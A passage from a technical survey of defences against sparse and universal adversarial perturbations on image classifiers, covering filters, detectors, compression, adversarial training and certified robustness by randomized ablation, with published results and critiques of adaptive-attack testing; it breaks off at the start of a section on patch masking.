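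An attacker can get past a median filter by treating it as one more layer of the model and computing the perturbation through both. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, computing a separate perturbation for each image. The resulting examples were no more distorted than those for a model without the filter, and the paper concludes that the filter alone doesn't stop an adaptive attacker.

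To get past a median filter, a sparse universal attack would have to group its dots so that they form a majority in many of the filter's windows. The 4×4 blocks already do this. Without a filter, they still change 78.5% of DenseNet161's labels and work best on the ResNets, but they mostly fail on ViT. A median filter may therefore force attackers to use patterns that work badly on transformers, while giving the ResNets little protection.

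In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) developed a method for cleaning images after attacks that change only a few pixels. A few strong wave patterns describe most of a natural image, and their algorithm estimates these patterns even when an attacker has set a limited number of pixels to arbitrary values. They report success against two few-pixel attacks on small greyscale images and against the adversarial patch on ImageNet. All three attacks predate the defence, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who exceeds the assumed number of pixels or designs changes that survive the estimation.

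### Limits on activations

Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another defence against their own attack. Dots this strong should push values inside the network (its activations) out of their normal range, so the defender could cap them at every layer. To set the caps, the defender would run ordinary images through the network and record how high each value usually goes. If a unit normally stays below 4 and a dot pushes it to 9, the next layer would receive 4.

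They warn that the limits must be estimated carefully, which they call infeasible when the pattern was computed on a different model. This shouldn't trouble defenders, who can measure their own networks on clean images whatever model the attacker used. A more serious problem is that the attack works best at q = 1, which gives no special weight to the largest change in a layer, so a pattern that changes thousands of units by a moderate amount could stay under most of the limits.

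*PatchGuard* (2020), a defence against patches, starts from a similar idea. It uses networks in which each internal value depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can affect few values and must make them abnormally high to change the label. By default, PatchGuard cuts off negative values but sets no upper limit. It instead masks the suspicious region, which allows a proof of robustness. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) lists a 2021 conference paper that is closer to the proposal because it clips the overall size of internal features to stop universal patches.

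An adaptive attacker would search for a pattern with the limits switched on. A value at its limit doesn't respond to small changes in the image, so the attacker gets no useful gradient from it, but they could replace the limit with a smoother function during the search or use random search. No one has yet run that test on scattered dots, so activation limits take little compute but have no measured benefit against them.

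### Learned correction of the input

A defender can train a network to undo the perturbation instead of using a fixed filter. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) placed a small network in front of a classifier with frozen weights. They trained the small network on clean and perturbed images so that the classifier would give each corrected image the label it had given the clean one. A separate detector examines what the correction changed, and the system uses the corrected image only if the detector detects a perturbation.

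For each classifier and each of two pattern types, 20 universal patterns were used for training, along with synthetic ones, and five others were kept for the test. On GoogLeNet, the complete system kept 96.4% to 97.4% of the classifier's clean accuracy when the training and test patterns were of the same type.

Half of the test images in this measure were unperturbed, which inflates the score. Each pattern fooled the classifier on at least 80% of images, so an undefended classifier would score roughly 60%. When Akhtar and colleagues trained the system on patterns for GoogLeNet and tested it on patterns for CaffeNet, it scored as low as 73.8%. If accuracy on the clean half was unaffected, the attacked half kept only about 48% of its accuracy.

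Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker with access to the correction network could use it to compute stronger attacks. They recommend keeping the network secret and add that stronger perturbations would be easier to detect, but they tested neither point.

An attacker may not need access to get past a correction network. In the GoogLeNet results above, the network reduced the fooling rate to 21.4% for patterns from the algorithm it was trained on, but only to 52.5% for patterns from the 2018 method. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* attributes this difference to the training set. The bilateral filter, which needs no training, beat the correction network on the 2018 pattern by 30 percentage points. All of these patterns were dense and faint, so training a network on them gives it no examples of saturated dots to repair.

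### Detectors

A detector only has to decide whether an image has been attacked. When one is in use, the attacker's pattern must both change the label and get past the detector. The operator must also deal with false alarms, each of which blocks an ordinary image or sends it to a person for review.

*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes AEPECKER, a detector for few-pixel attacks. On average, 90% of the pixels that such attacks alter have extreme values, and AEPECKER looks for these. An adaptive attacker has to use less extreme values, and then usually needs to alter more pixels. In the paper's tests, an adaptive attack of this kind had difficulty getting past the detector.

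That is more than has been shown for most of these defences, but the developers ran the test themselves, on targeted attacks made for single images. Ghosh and colleagues' universal patterns suggest a way around the defence. Their 100-pixel pattern fooled VGG16 on more than half of the images with only mild changes of colour. If that result holds up, universal attacks can work without extreme pixel values.

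Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, propose a detector for adversarial patches that should also work on noisy images. They pasted ten published patches onto photographs from the public collections ImageNet and COCO. A standard pretrained network turns each picture into a list of features, and a simple classifier uses them to label the picture clean or patched.

The best detector using VGG16 features was right on 99% of images when it was trained and tested on the same patch. Kumar and Agarwal say that such accuracy "can provide a false sense of security", and they also trained detectors on one patch and tested them on the other nine. The best combination, which used features from a vision transformer, averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding noise that was not in the training data lowered accuracy by another five or six points.

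If the detector errs equally often on clean and patched pictures, it would flag about one ordinary photograph in five, which few operators could tolerate. The ten patches were made before the detector existed, to fool three older classifiers, so none was designed to avoid it. An attacker with a copy of the detector could compute gradients through the feature network and the simple classifier together and search for a patch that fools both. The published experiments don't include that attack, so the 77% to 80% may be optimistic.

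### Cleaning by compression or diffusion

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of a faint perturbation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested how well compression protects a classifier when the attacker knows about it. Before classifying each ImageNet photograph, they compressed and decompressed it with JPEG or one of several neural networks trained for compression. Some of these networks are designed for realism, meaning that they replace the lost detail with plausible detail.

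The attacks were white-box or weaker, and each perturbation was made for one image. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 when each pixel value may change by 4/255 and the attack takes ten gradient steps.

| Compressor | No attack | Attack ignores the compressor | Gradients through the compressor | Gradients through an imitation of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
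| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 47.6 |

Accuracy with JPEG compression falls below 9% when the attacker uses gradients through the compressor. Attacks computed without accounting for compression hardly harm most of these systems, so testing only with those attacks would make JPEG look like a good defence.

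The Hyperprior results can mislead in a different way. Accuracy stays at 78.8% when the attacker uses gradients through this compressor. Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random numbers and the attack did about as well, so the gradients carried no information. They then computed the output with the real compressor but took the gradients from a second network trained to imitate it. Accuracy fell to 1%. The defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, an effect called gradient masking.

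High-realism CRDR was the most robust, and Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, rather than gradient masking, makes it hard to attack. But its 35.9% accuracy depends heavily on the ten-step limit. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy fell to 23.3% after 50 steps and 19.2% after 400. With a budget of 8/255, it fell to 6.5% after 400 steps. The high-realism version still beat the low-realism one, which fell to 7.7% at 4/255, so realism seems to help, though part of the lead reflects higher clean accuracy.

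Compression also didn't help models that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues used high-realism CRDR to compress the inputs to eleven top models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, accuracy fell on every one. An operator who can obtain an adversarially trained model therefore has little reason to add this compressor.

Images can also be cleaned with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. The defence adds noise to the image and lets the model remove it, ideally together with the perturbation. One such defence took over 60 minutes to process 100 images on a high-end graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. That is far too slow for a camera, and it also makes thorough attacks slow to run. Two diffusion defences have published accuracies of 38.7% and 42.2% at 4/255, but Räber and colleagues point out that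 the second defence's developers tested it only with the attack that had broken the first. When Räber and colleagues ran a small test of the second defence at 8/255, its accuracy was about 20%.

All of these attacks were dense, faint and made for one image at a time, so the figures may be too high or too low for a sparse universal pattern. Saturated dots are much stronger than a change of 4/255, and a compressor that reproduces pictures faithfully may also reproduce the dots. But the perturbations that succeeded against the compressors followed the edges of the objects in each picture, which a fixed pattern can't do. Testing the published sparse patterns behind JPEG or CRDR would take little computing, but a fair test also has to compute a new pattern through the compressor.

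## Training models on attacked images

Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images and trains the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. The finished model runs at normal speed and has no separate filter or detector for an attacker to bypass. However, training takes longer, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

### The two loops of adversarial training

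Write θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the true class a lower probability. Each image xᵢ has a true label yᵢ and its own perturbation δᵢ. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ], with every δᵢ within the budget.

The inner loop handles the maximum by holding the weights fixed and searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each image, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the budget, and repeats. The outer loop holds the perturbations fixed and takes one ordinary training step, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

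Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps per batch takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Using fewer steps reduces the computing needed, but a network trained only on weak attacks may fail against strong ones. Certified training avoids this dependence on attack strength by replacing the search for attacks with a provable bound on the loss.

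### One perturbation for many images

To train against universal perturbations, the defender moves the maximum outside the sum:

min over θ of max over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with δ within the budget.

A single perturbation δ now has to raise the average loss over all the images. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) prove in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that the worst average loss under a universal attack lies between the average loss without an attack and the average loss when each image is attacked separately. Suppose there are two images and two allowed perturbations, one that fools the classifier only on the first image and one that fools it only on the second. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image fools the classifier on both, while a universal attacker has to use the same perturbation for both images and fools it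 on only one.

Training against attacks computed separately for each image also protects against universal attacks within the same perturbation budget, if the search for attacks during training is strong enough. Training only against universal attacks is a weaker defence because it doesn't ensure protection against per-image ones, but it constrains the network less, which leaves more room for accuracy on ordinary images.

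It can also take much less computing. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) keeps one perturbation throughout training. Each batch is used to update the weights once and then the perturbation once, using the average slope over the batch. The perturbation needs no inner loop because it improves gradually over thousands of batches. This method takes about twice as much computing as ordinary training, and a variant that makes both updates at the same time takes almost no more than ordinary training.

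They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale for each value. The figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Separate one-step attacks | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Separate PGD attacks | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 |

The universal pattern lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one percentage point and the universally trained network's by about two, so both resist it well. Universal training does better because it reduces accuracy on clean images less. The comparison leaves out attacks made for single images, which the PGD-trained network should resist better.

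Universal patterns on ImageNet are usually limited to changing each value by at most 10/255. Shafahi and colleagues considered it infeasible to train a model against a separate attack for each image at that limit, which gave them another reason to use a shared perturbation.

Mummadi and colleagues split each batch into groups and use PGD to compute one perturbation per group. A batch of 64 images in groups of 16, for example, needs four perturbations. With groups of one image, the method is ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring it closer to universal training. It takes about as much computation as PGD training with a separate attack for each image, so its advantage is again higher accuracy on clean images.

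The two teams disagree about whether the perturbation has to be rebuilt for every batch. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a single, slowly changing perturbation can keep up as the model's weights change. Shafahi and colleagues object that rebuilding it each time slows training, and their CIFAR-10 results suggest that gradual updates were good enough there.

Both methods improve on retraining with a fixed set of patterns. In the 2016 experiments, a new pattern still fooled VGG-F on about 80% of images after such retraining. Mummadi and colleagues think networks overfit to the fixed set. Against networks trained with their own method, universal attacks needed perturbations about three times as large for image classification and five times as large for labeling every pixel in street scenes. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 5%. The perturbations that still worked were clearly visible,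 which removes the advantage of a faint pattern but matters less for sparse attacks, which are visible anyway.

### Democratic Training

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes a way to repair a trained network without computing any universal patterns. The method starts from an idea close to Zhang and colleagues' view that a universal pattern acts as a feature strong enough to outweigh the photograph. If so, a few units in the network's deep layers should dominate the response to an attacked image.

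They measure this with entropy. For one layer, they turn the outputs of its units into shares pₖ that sum to 1, using softmax, and calculate

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

If four units each have a share of 0.25, H is 1.39. If one unit has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is 0.17. In a deep layer of a ResNet50, H was 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for images with a universal pattern.

The repair uses at most 5% of the original training set. For each clean image, a PGD-like search finds a separate small perturbation that lowers the entropy of a deep layer. The search doesn't require knowing which class an attacker might target. The network then trains on both versions of the image with the correct label, so it learns not to rely on a few dominant features.

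Sun and colleagues tested the repair on seven convolutional networks, three of them trained on ImageNet. Before the repair, the networks assigned an average of 79.4% of attacked images from other classes to the attacker's chosen class. The repair reduced this success rate to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by about two percentage points, and the repair took an average of 19 minutes per network.

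They also tried four other universal attacks on six of the networks:

| Attack | Success rate before repair | Success rate after repair | Accuracy under attack after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-based pattern | 49.7% | 0.9% | 73.4% |
| LaVAN, a patch on 2% of the image | 60.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| GAP, a pattern from a generator network | 63.2% | 2.5% | 71.3% |
| SGA, a gradient-based pattern | 79.0% | 2.9% | 66.2% |

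An attack with a low targeted success rate can still cause many errors. The repaired VGG19 assigned the chosen class to only 4.1% of images with the LaVAN patch, but it labelled 34.3% of them correctly. Its accuracy on clean images was about 66%, so the patch caused errors on roughly a third of all images.

The attacks in these tests were also computed before the networks were repaired. When Sun and colleagues computed new patterns on six repaired networks, the average success rate rose to 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%, and accuracy under attack fell to 48.6%. These results are still far better than those with no defence, and they are a better estimate of what an attacker with the repaired weights could do.

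In another test, the attacker tries to evade the defence by keeping the entropy high, and succeeds at most 0.1% of the time on the repaired ResNet50. This is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because the attacker evidently optimised against the original network. The same test gives 0.1% even with the entropy term switched off, while a pattern computed afresh on the repaired network succeeds 11.5% of the time. Nobody has yet tested an attacker who both controls entropy and has access to the repaired weights.

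Untargeted patterns were harder to stop. Their average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but on VGG19 it was still 55.9%. On that network, Sun and colleagues found no clear difference in entropy between clean images and images with untargeted patterns, so the repair has less to correct.

Sun and colleagues claim that their method, Democratic Training, beats adversarial training for the same amount of computation, and their results support this for short fine-tuning runs. But TRADES, a form of adversarial training, did better under attack. It also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, and it reached 81.6% accuracy under attack on six networks, compared with an average of about 67% for Democratic Training. TRADES lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points, so the choice between them depends on how often the operator expects an attack.

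In the same comparison, universal patterns still succeeded on 55.9% of images against the 2021 defence that clips the size of internal features. This is a discouraging sign for activation limits, although the comparison didn't test them against scattered dots.

### Why gradient steps fail on a pixel count

Training against sparse attacks needs an inner loop that finds good pixels quickly, which ordinary PGD does badly. Suppose that only one pixel may change, and that the current perturbation changes pixel A by 0.8. Pixel B would be a better choice, so a gradient step adds 0.05 to A and 0.2 to B. But the one-pixel limit means that PGD keeps only the larger change, 0.85 at A, and resets B to zero. The same thing happens at every later step, so the search never moves to B.

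Sparse-PGD avoids this by storing positions and strengths separately. In *Sparse-PGD*, the perturbation is δ = p ⊙ m, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The magnitudes p hold a possible colour change for every pixel. The mask m holds a 1 for each pixel that the attack changes and a 0 for the rest. Behind the mask is a list of continuous scores, one per pixel. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate how the loss responds to a change in each pixel of the perturbed image.
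2. Move the magnitudes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping all pixel values valid.
3. Adjust each pixel's score by its estimated effect on the loss.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the others.

The scores carry over between rounds. If A starts at 1.0 and B at 0.4, and each round adds 0.05 to A and 0.2 to B, B overtakes A in the fifth round and the mask switches. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new random scores.

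During training, Sparse-PGD runs for 20 rounds per batch and waits ten rounds before drawing new scores. On CIFAR-10, it can change up to 120 pixels in training, compared with 20 in testing. Random search is a stronger attack on some models, but it needs far more than 20 tries to find a good perturbation, and training with only 20 gave poor results.

### How well the sparse-trained models did

*Sparse-PGD* reports results for plain sparse training and for a variant that uses TRADES. The test combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Croce and colleagues' random search, each with up to 10,000 iterations per image.

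| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Plain sparse | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Sparse with TRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Plain sparse | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| Road signs, 600 pixels | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% |
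| Road signs, 600 pixels | Plain sparse | 99.8% | 85.4% |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 200 pixels are about 0.4% of each image. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES variant has higher clean and robust accuracy than plain sparse training, while models trained for other budgets have at most 17% accuracy under the same attack.

However, patch tests in the same paper show that these robust accuracies are overestimates. Two 10×10 patches change at most 200 pixels, which is within the 200-pixel budget. Under this attack, the sparse-trained ImageNet-100 model labelled only 10.0% of images correctly. Its robust accuracy at 200 pixels therefore can't be higher than 10.0%, although the test with scattered pixels gave 61.2%. On CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches change at most 18 pixels and reduce the TRADES variant's accuracy from 61.7% to 46.7%.

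A pixel-count budget permits any arrangement of the pixels, including compact squares. The patch results are therefore more likely to reflect a weakness in the search than a failure to generalise to unseen types of perturbation, which is the paper's explanation. A search that chooses pixels one by one probably rarely assembles a solid square, so both the training attack and the test attack missed the most damaging arrangements. Sparse training still helps, since the ordinary ImageNet-100 model kept only 4.0% under the two patches, but it helps much less than the main results suggest.

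### Why single-step training collapses

Training against sparse attacks is slow because it runs 20 attack rounds per batch. On a single graphics card, it took more than five hours for CIFAR-10 and 325 hours for ImageNet-100. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried cutting the 20 rounds to one, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for plain adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% for the TRADES variant.

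The plain model had overfitted to the weak attack. One such network correctly labelled 77.5% of clean images, 90.4% of images under the one-step attack, and none under the full attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It also happens in training against faint, dense perturbations, usually because a single step gives the perturbation the wrong strength.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether strength was also the problem here by scaling the one-step perturbation to various fractions of its full size. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The one-step attack had perturbed the wrong pixels, so remedies that adjust only the strength were of little use.

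A second difficulty is that the loss changes abruptly as the weights change. After a small update, a completely different set of pixels may be the most damaging, and the slope that guides training jumps. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes for two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for each. Zhong and colleagues derive a bound of the form

‖g₁ − g₂‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B, where B grows with ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖.

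The term B remains even when the two sets of weights are almost the same. On CIFAR-10, two perturbations limited to 8/255 per value can be at most about 3.5 apart in straight-line distance. Two perturbations that each change 120 pixels can be up to about 27 apart, so the jumps can be much larger in the second case.

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. They mix the clean loss with the attacked loss,

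(1 − α) L(θ, x, y) + α max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where a smaller α makes training more stable but gives less weight to robustness. They also use soft labels, which give some probability to other classes instead of assigning 100% to the true one. Soft labels can come from the network's prediction for the clean image, as in TRADES, or from an average of its earlier predictions.

Mixing the losses alone raised robust accuracy only to 2.6%, while soft labels from earlier predictions raised it to 29.3%. The full method, Fast-LS-l0, combines one-step TRADES with these soft labels and random noise on the training images. The table compares it with 20-round training on CIFAR-10.

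| Method | Training time | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds, TRADES | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| 20 rounds, TRADES, extra soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| One round, Fast-LS-l0 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l0 saves most of the training time, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower than that of the original TRADES variant. White-box attacks and random search also give much closer results on the new model, leaving about 67% and 65% of images correctly labelled, compared with a gap of about 39 points on the plain 20-round model, so the new model's gradients are probably less misleading. But Zhong and colleagues leave patches to future work, so the 63.0% may be too high for the same reason as the earlier figures.

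### Universal sparse patterns on ImageNet

None of these experiments tests a model trained on attacked images against a universal pattern of scattered pixels on ImageNet. *Sparse-PGD* and Zhong and colleagues attack each image separately, so high robust accuracy in their tests would also guarantee resistance to universal patterns of the same size. For the ImageNet-100 model, however, the patch results mean that the guaranteed accuracy is at most 10%. Kuvshinova and colleagues' pattern also changes about 2,509 pixels, more than 12 times the number changed in the ImageNet-100 test and more than twice the 1,200 used to train that model.

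The closest test used the LaVAN patch, which covers about 1,000 pixels of a 224×224 image. After Democratic Training, accuracy under this patch was 67.7% on ResNet50, 62.1% on GoogLeNet and 34.3% on VGG19. However, Sun and colleagues computed the patches before this repair, and a connected patch may affect a network differently from scattered dots. A useful next experiment would be to compute a new sparse universal pattern for each repaired network and compare it with random dots.

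### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models often report clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives average accuracies in percent and the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first against an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and then against the best ordinary model.

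| Images and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss, similar architecture | Loss, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The comparison with a similar architecture gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also differ in size, design and training data. On ImageNet, a loss of 8.5 points means about one extra mistake for every 12 photographs, whether or not anyone attacks the system.

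About half of the robust models have no published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, so Bunzel matched them to a related one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but the ordinary models come from older training recipes, and newer recipes would widen the gap. The figures cover only robust models from 2024 or earlier.

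The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1%. Robustness and clean accuracy can therefore be more compatible than the averages suggest, though this model's clean accuracy is still 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model.

VanillaBench covers only l-infinity and l2 budgets. Sparse training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with TRADES and 9.4 without it. The sparse-trained ImageNet-100 model was 3.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but that is a difference of only 16 out of 500 test images. Universal training on CIFAR-10 and Democratic Training each lowered accuracy by about two points, in line with the weaker protection they aim for.

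### Training against several budgets

An attacker can choose between a faint pattern, scattered dots and a sticker, so a defender wants one model that resists all three. In principle, the inner loop could run an attack for each budget, and the model could train on whichever perturbation raises the loss most on each image. Training on the average loss over the attacks is smoother, but a low average can hide poor protection against one of them.

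Cost is the first obstacle. Three attacks of 20 rounds each would roughly triple the 325 hours that sparse training took on ImageNet-100. The second is that training on one arrangement of pixels protects poorly against another, as these results from *Sparse-PGD* show:

| Attack | Accuracy after training on scattered pixels | Accuracy after training on the same kind of patch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 46.7% | 72.3% |
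| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 10.0% | 35.8% |

Each patch-trained model learned from a single patch size, and the paper doesn't report how these models perform against scattered pixels or faint patterns. On ImageNet-100, training on 10×10 patches gave a clean accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 86.2% for training on scattered pixels. Even when trained on the kind of patch used in the attack, the model mislabelled almost two-thirds of the attacked images, so adding more budgets to the inner loop would not by itself make the model reliable against patches.

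## What can be proved about resistance to sparse and universal attacks

A model that withstands every published attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate rules this out for perturbations within a stated budget by proving that none of them can change a prediction, or that none can push accuracy below some level. Researchers have certified classifiers against changes to a few dozen scattered pixels, against one patch covering a few per cent of the image, and against faint universal patterns on small images. None of the methods described below can certify an ImageNet classifier against scattered changes to 5% of the pixels.

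### What a certificate guarantees

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly under any attack within the budget. It is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks, whereas measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. The lower bound holds even if the attacker has the weights and knows the defence.

The proved lower bound on robustness can be far below the upper bound found by an attack. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built a classifier for handwritten digits and proved that, for more than half of the test images, changing any eight pixels would not alter its correct prediction. The attack they tried had to change 31 pixels to fool it on the median image. The typical image can therefore withstand between 8 and 30 changed pixels,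 and only the lower figure is safe to rely on.

An image can lack a certificate even when no attack could break it, because most proof methods simplify the calculation by assuming something worse than can really happen. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model trained with one robustness method scores poorly under a verifier that doesn't match that method.

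The guarantee also covers only attacks within the budget, so a proof for 16 pixels gives no information about 17. Computing certified accuracy requires true labels, so developers compute it on a labelled test set and use the result as an estimate for new images. A position paper, *Position* (2025), argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### Voting over a few random pixels

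Levine and Feizi's method, randomized ablation, hides most of the image from the network:

1. Choose k of the image's d pixels at random and blank out all the others.
2. Label the result with a network trained on images blanked out in this way.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the label with the most votes.

The network has to distinguish a blank pixel from a black one, so it receives both v and 1 − v for each colour value v. A black pixel is encoded as three zeros followed by three ones, and a blank pixel as six zeros.

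Now suppose that an attacker changes r pixels. Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. Of these choices, C(d − r, k) contain none of the attacked pixels. The chance that a random copy misses the attack completely is therefore

q = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

Such a copy is identical to one made from the clean image, so it gets the same label. The attacker can change only the other votes, a share of 1 − q. If the correct label has a share p of the votes on the clean image, it keeps at least p − (1 − q) under any attack on r pixels, and it is certain to win if

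p − (1 − q) > 1/2.

An image of five pixels has ten possible copies that each keep two pixels. If the attacker changes one pixel, six copies don't contain it, so a correct label that had all ten votes keeps at least six. If the attacker changes two pixels, only three copies are sure to keep their label, which is too few to guarantee a majority.

A real image has too many possible copies to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimated p from 10,000 random copies per image. Their certificates hold with 95% confidence.

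### Why 5% of the pixels is out of reach

Since p can't exceed 1, the guarantee requires q to be above one half. Written out, q is a product of k factors:

q = (d − r)/d × (d − r − 1)/(d − 1) × … × (d − r − k + 1)/(d − k + 1)

If the attacker changes 5% of the pixels, each factor is about 0.95, so q is about 0.95^k, which is 0.513 for k = 13 and 0.488 for k = 14. Each copy can therefore keep at most 13 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image. With 13 pixels kept, the network would still have to label at least 98.7% of the copies correctly.

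Thirteen isolated pixels contain 39 colour values, which is hardly enough to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart. Even with 500 pixels per copy, Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier was only 52.75% accurate, compared with 76.15% for the same kind of network without the defence. A larger image wouldn't help, because the limit of 13 depends almost entirely on the share of pixels attacked rather than the number.

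A sharper analysis of the votes can't remove this limit, because when q is below one half, most copies contain an attacked pixel, and in the worst case they all vote for the same wrong label. Levine and Feizi also give a version of the certificate that compares the correct label with the runner-up, but it has the same limit, because the attacker can shift votes from the correct label to the runner-up.

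The method does certify ImageNet images against much smaller attacks. The table gives the results for a sample of 400 images. Its last column, calculated from the formula, is the largest r for which q stays above one half.

| Pixels kept per copy | Clean accuracy | Median certificate, all images | Median certificate, certified images only | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 0 pixels | 63 pixels | 69 pixels |
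| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 pixels | 33 pixels | 34 pixels |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 pixels | 16 pixels | 17 pixels |

The medians for certified images are close to the largest possible values, so the votes on those images must have been nearly unanimous. A better network could therefore certify more images but could hardly certify them against larger attacks.

With 1,000 pixels per copy, at least half of the images are safe against any change to 16 pixels, which covers the ten-pixel universal patterns of Ghosh and colleagues. With 500 pixels per copy, about a quarter of the images are safe against changes to 63 pixels. Croce and colleagues' random search changed fewer than 63 pixels and made an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabel nearly every image.

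Kuvshinova and colleagues' 2,509-pixel pattern is 36 times the size of the largest certificate possible in any of these settings. A weaker version, which only matches a dense attack on ResNet152, uses about 135 pixels. Certifying resistance even to that version would require copies of at most 256 pixels, about half the smallest number tested on ImageNet.

Later work has improved the certificates within these limits. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports that its classifier, Box-NN, achieves better certificates for most attack sizes than randomized ablation and two refinements of the voting approach from 2022 and 2023.

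Other researchers verify an existing network directly, without voting. Fast verifiers work only with sets that contain the average of any two of their members, but the average of two allowed sparse perturbations may change too many pixels. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) therefore work out the smallest such set that contains every allowed perturbation, and calculate exact bounds for a linear function over it. They report that this improves the leading few-pixel verifier by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest benchmarks. This is a useful gain for attacks on a few pixels, but it does not make the method practical for attacks on thousands.

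### Masking out a patch

A defender can prove much more if the changed pixels form one patch, because a single mask can then hide all of them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this fact in a method called double masking, which works with any image classifier.

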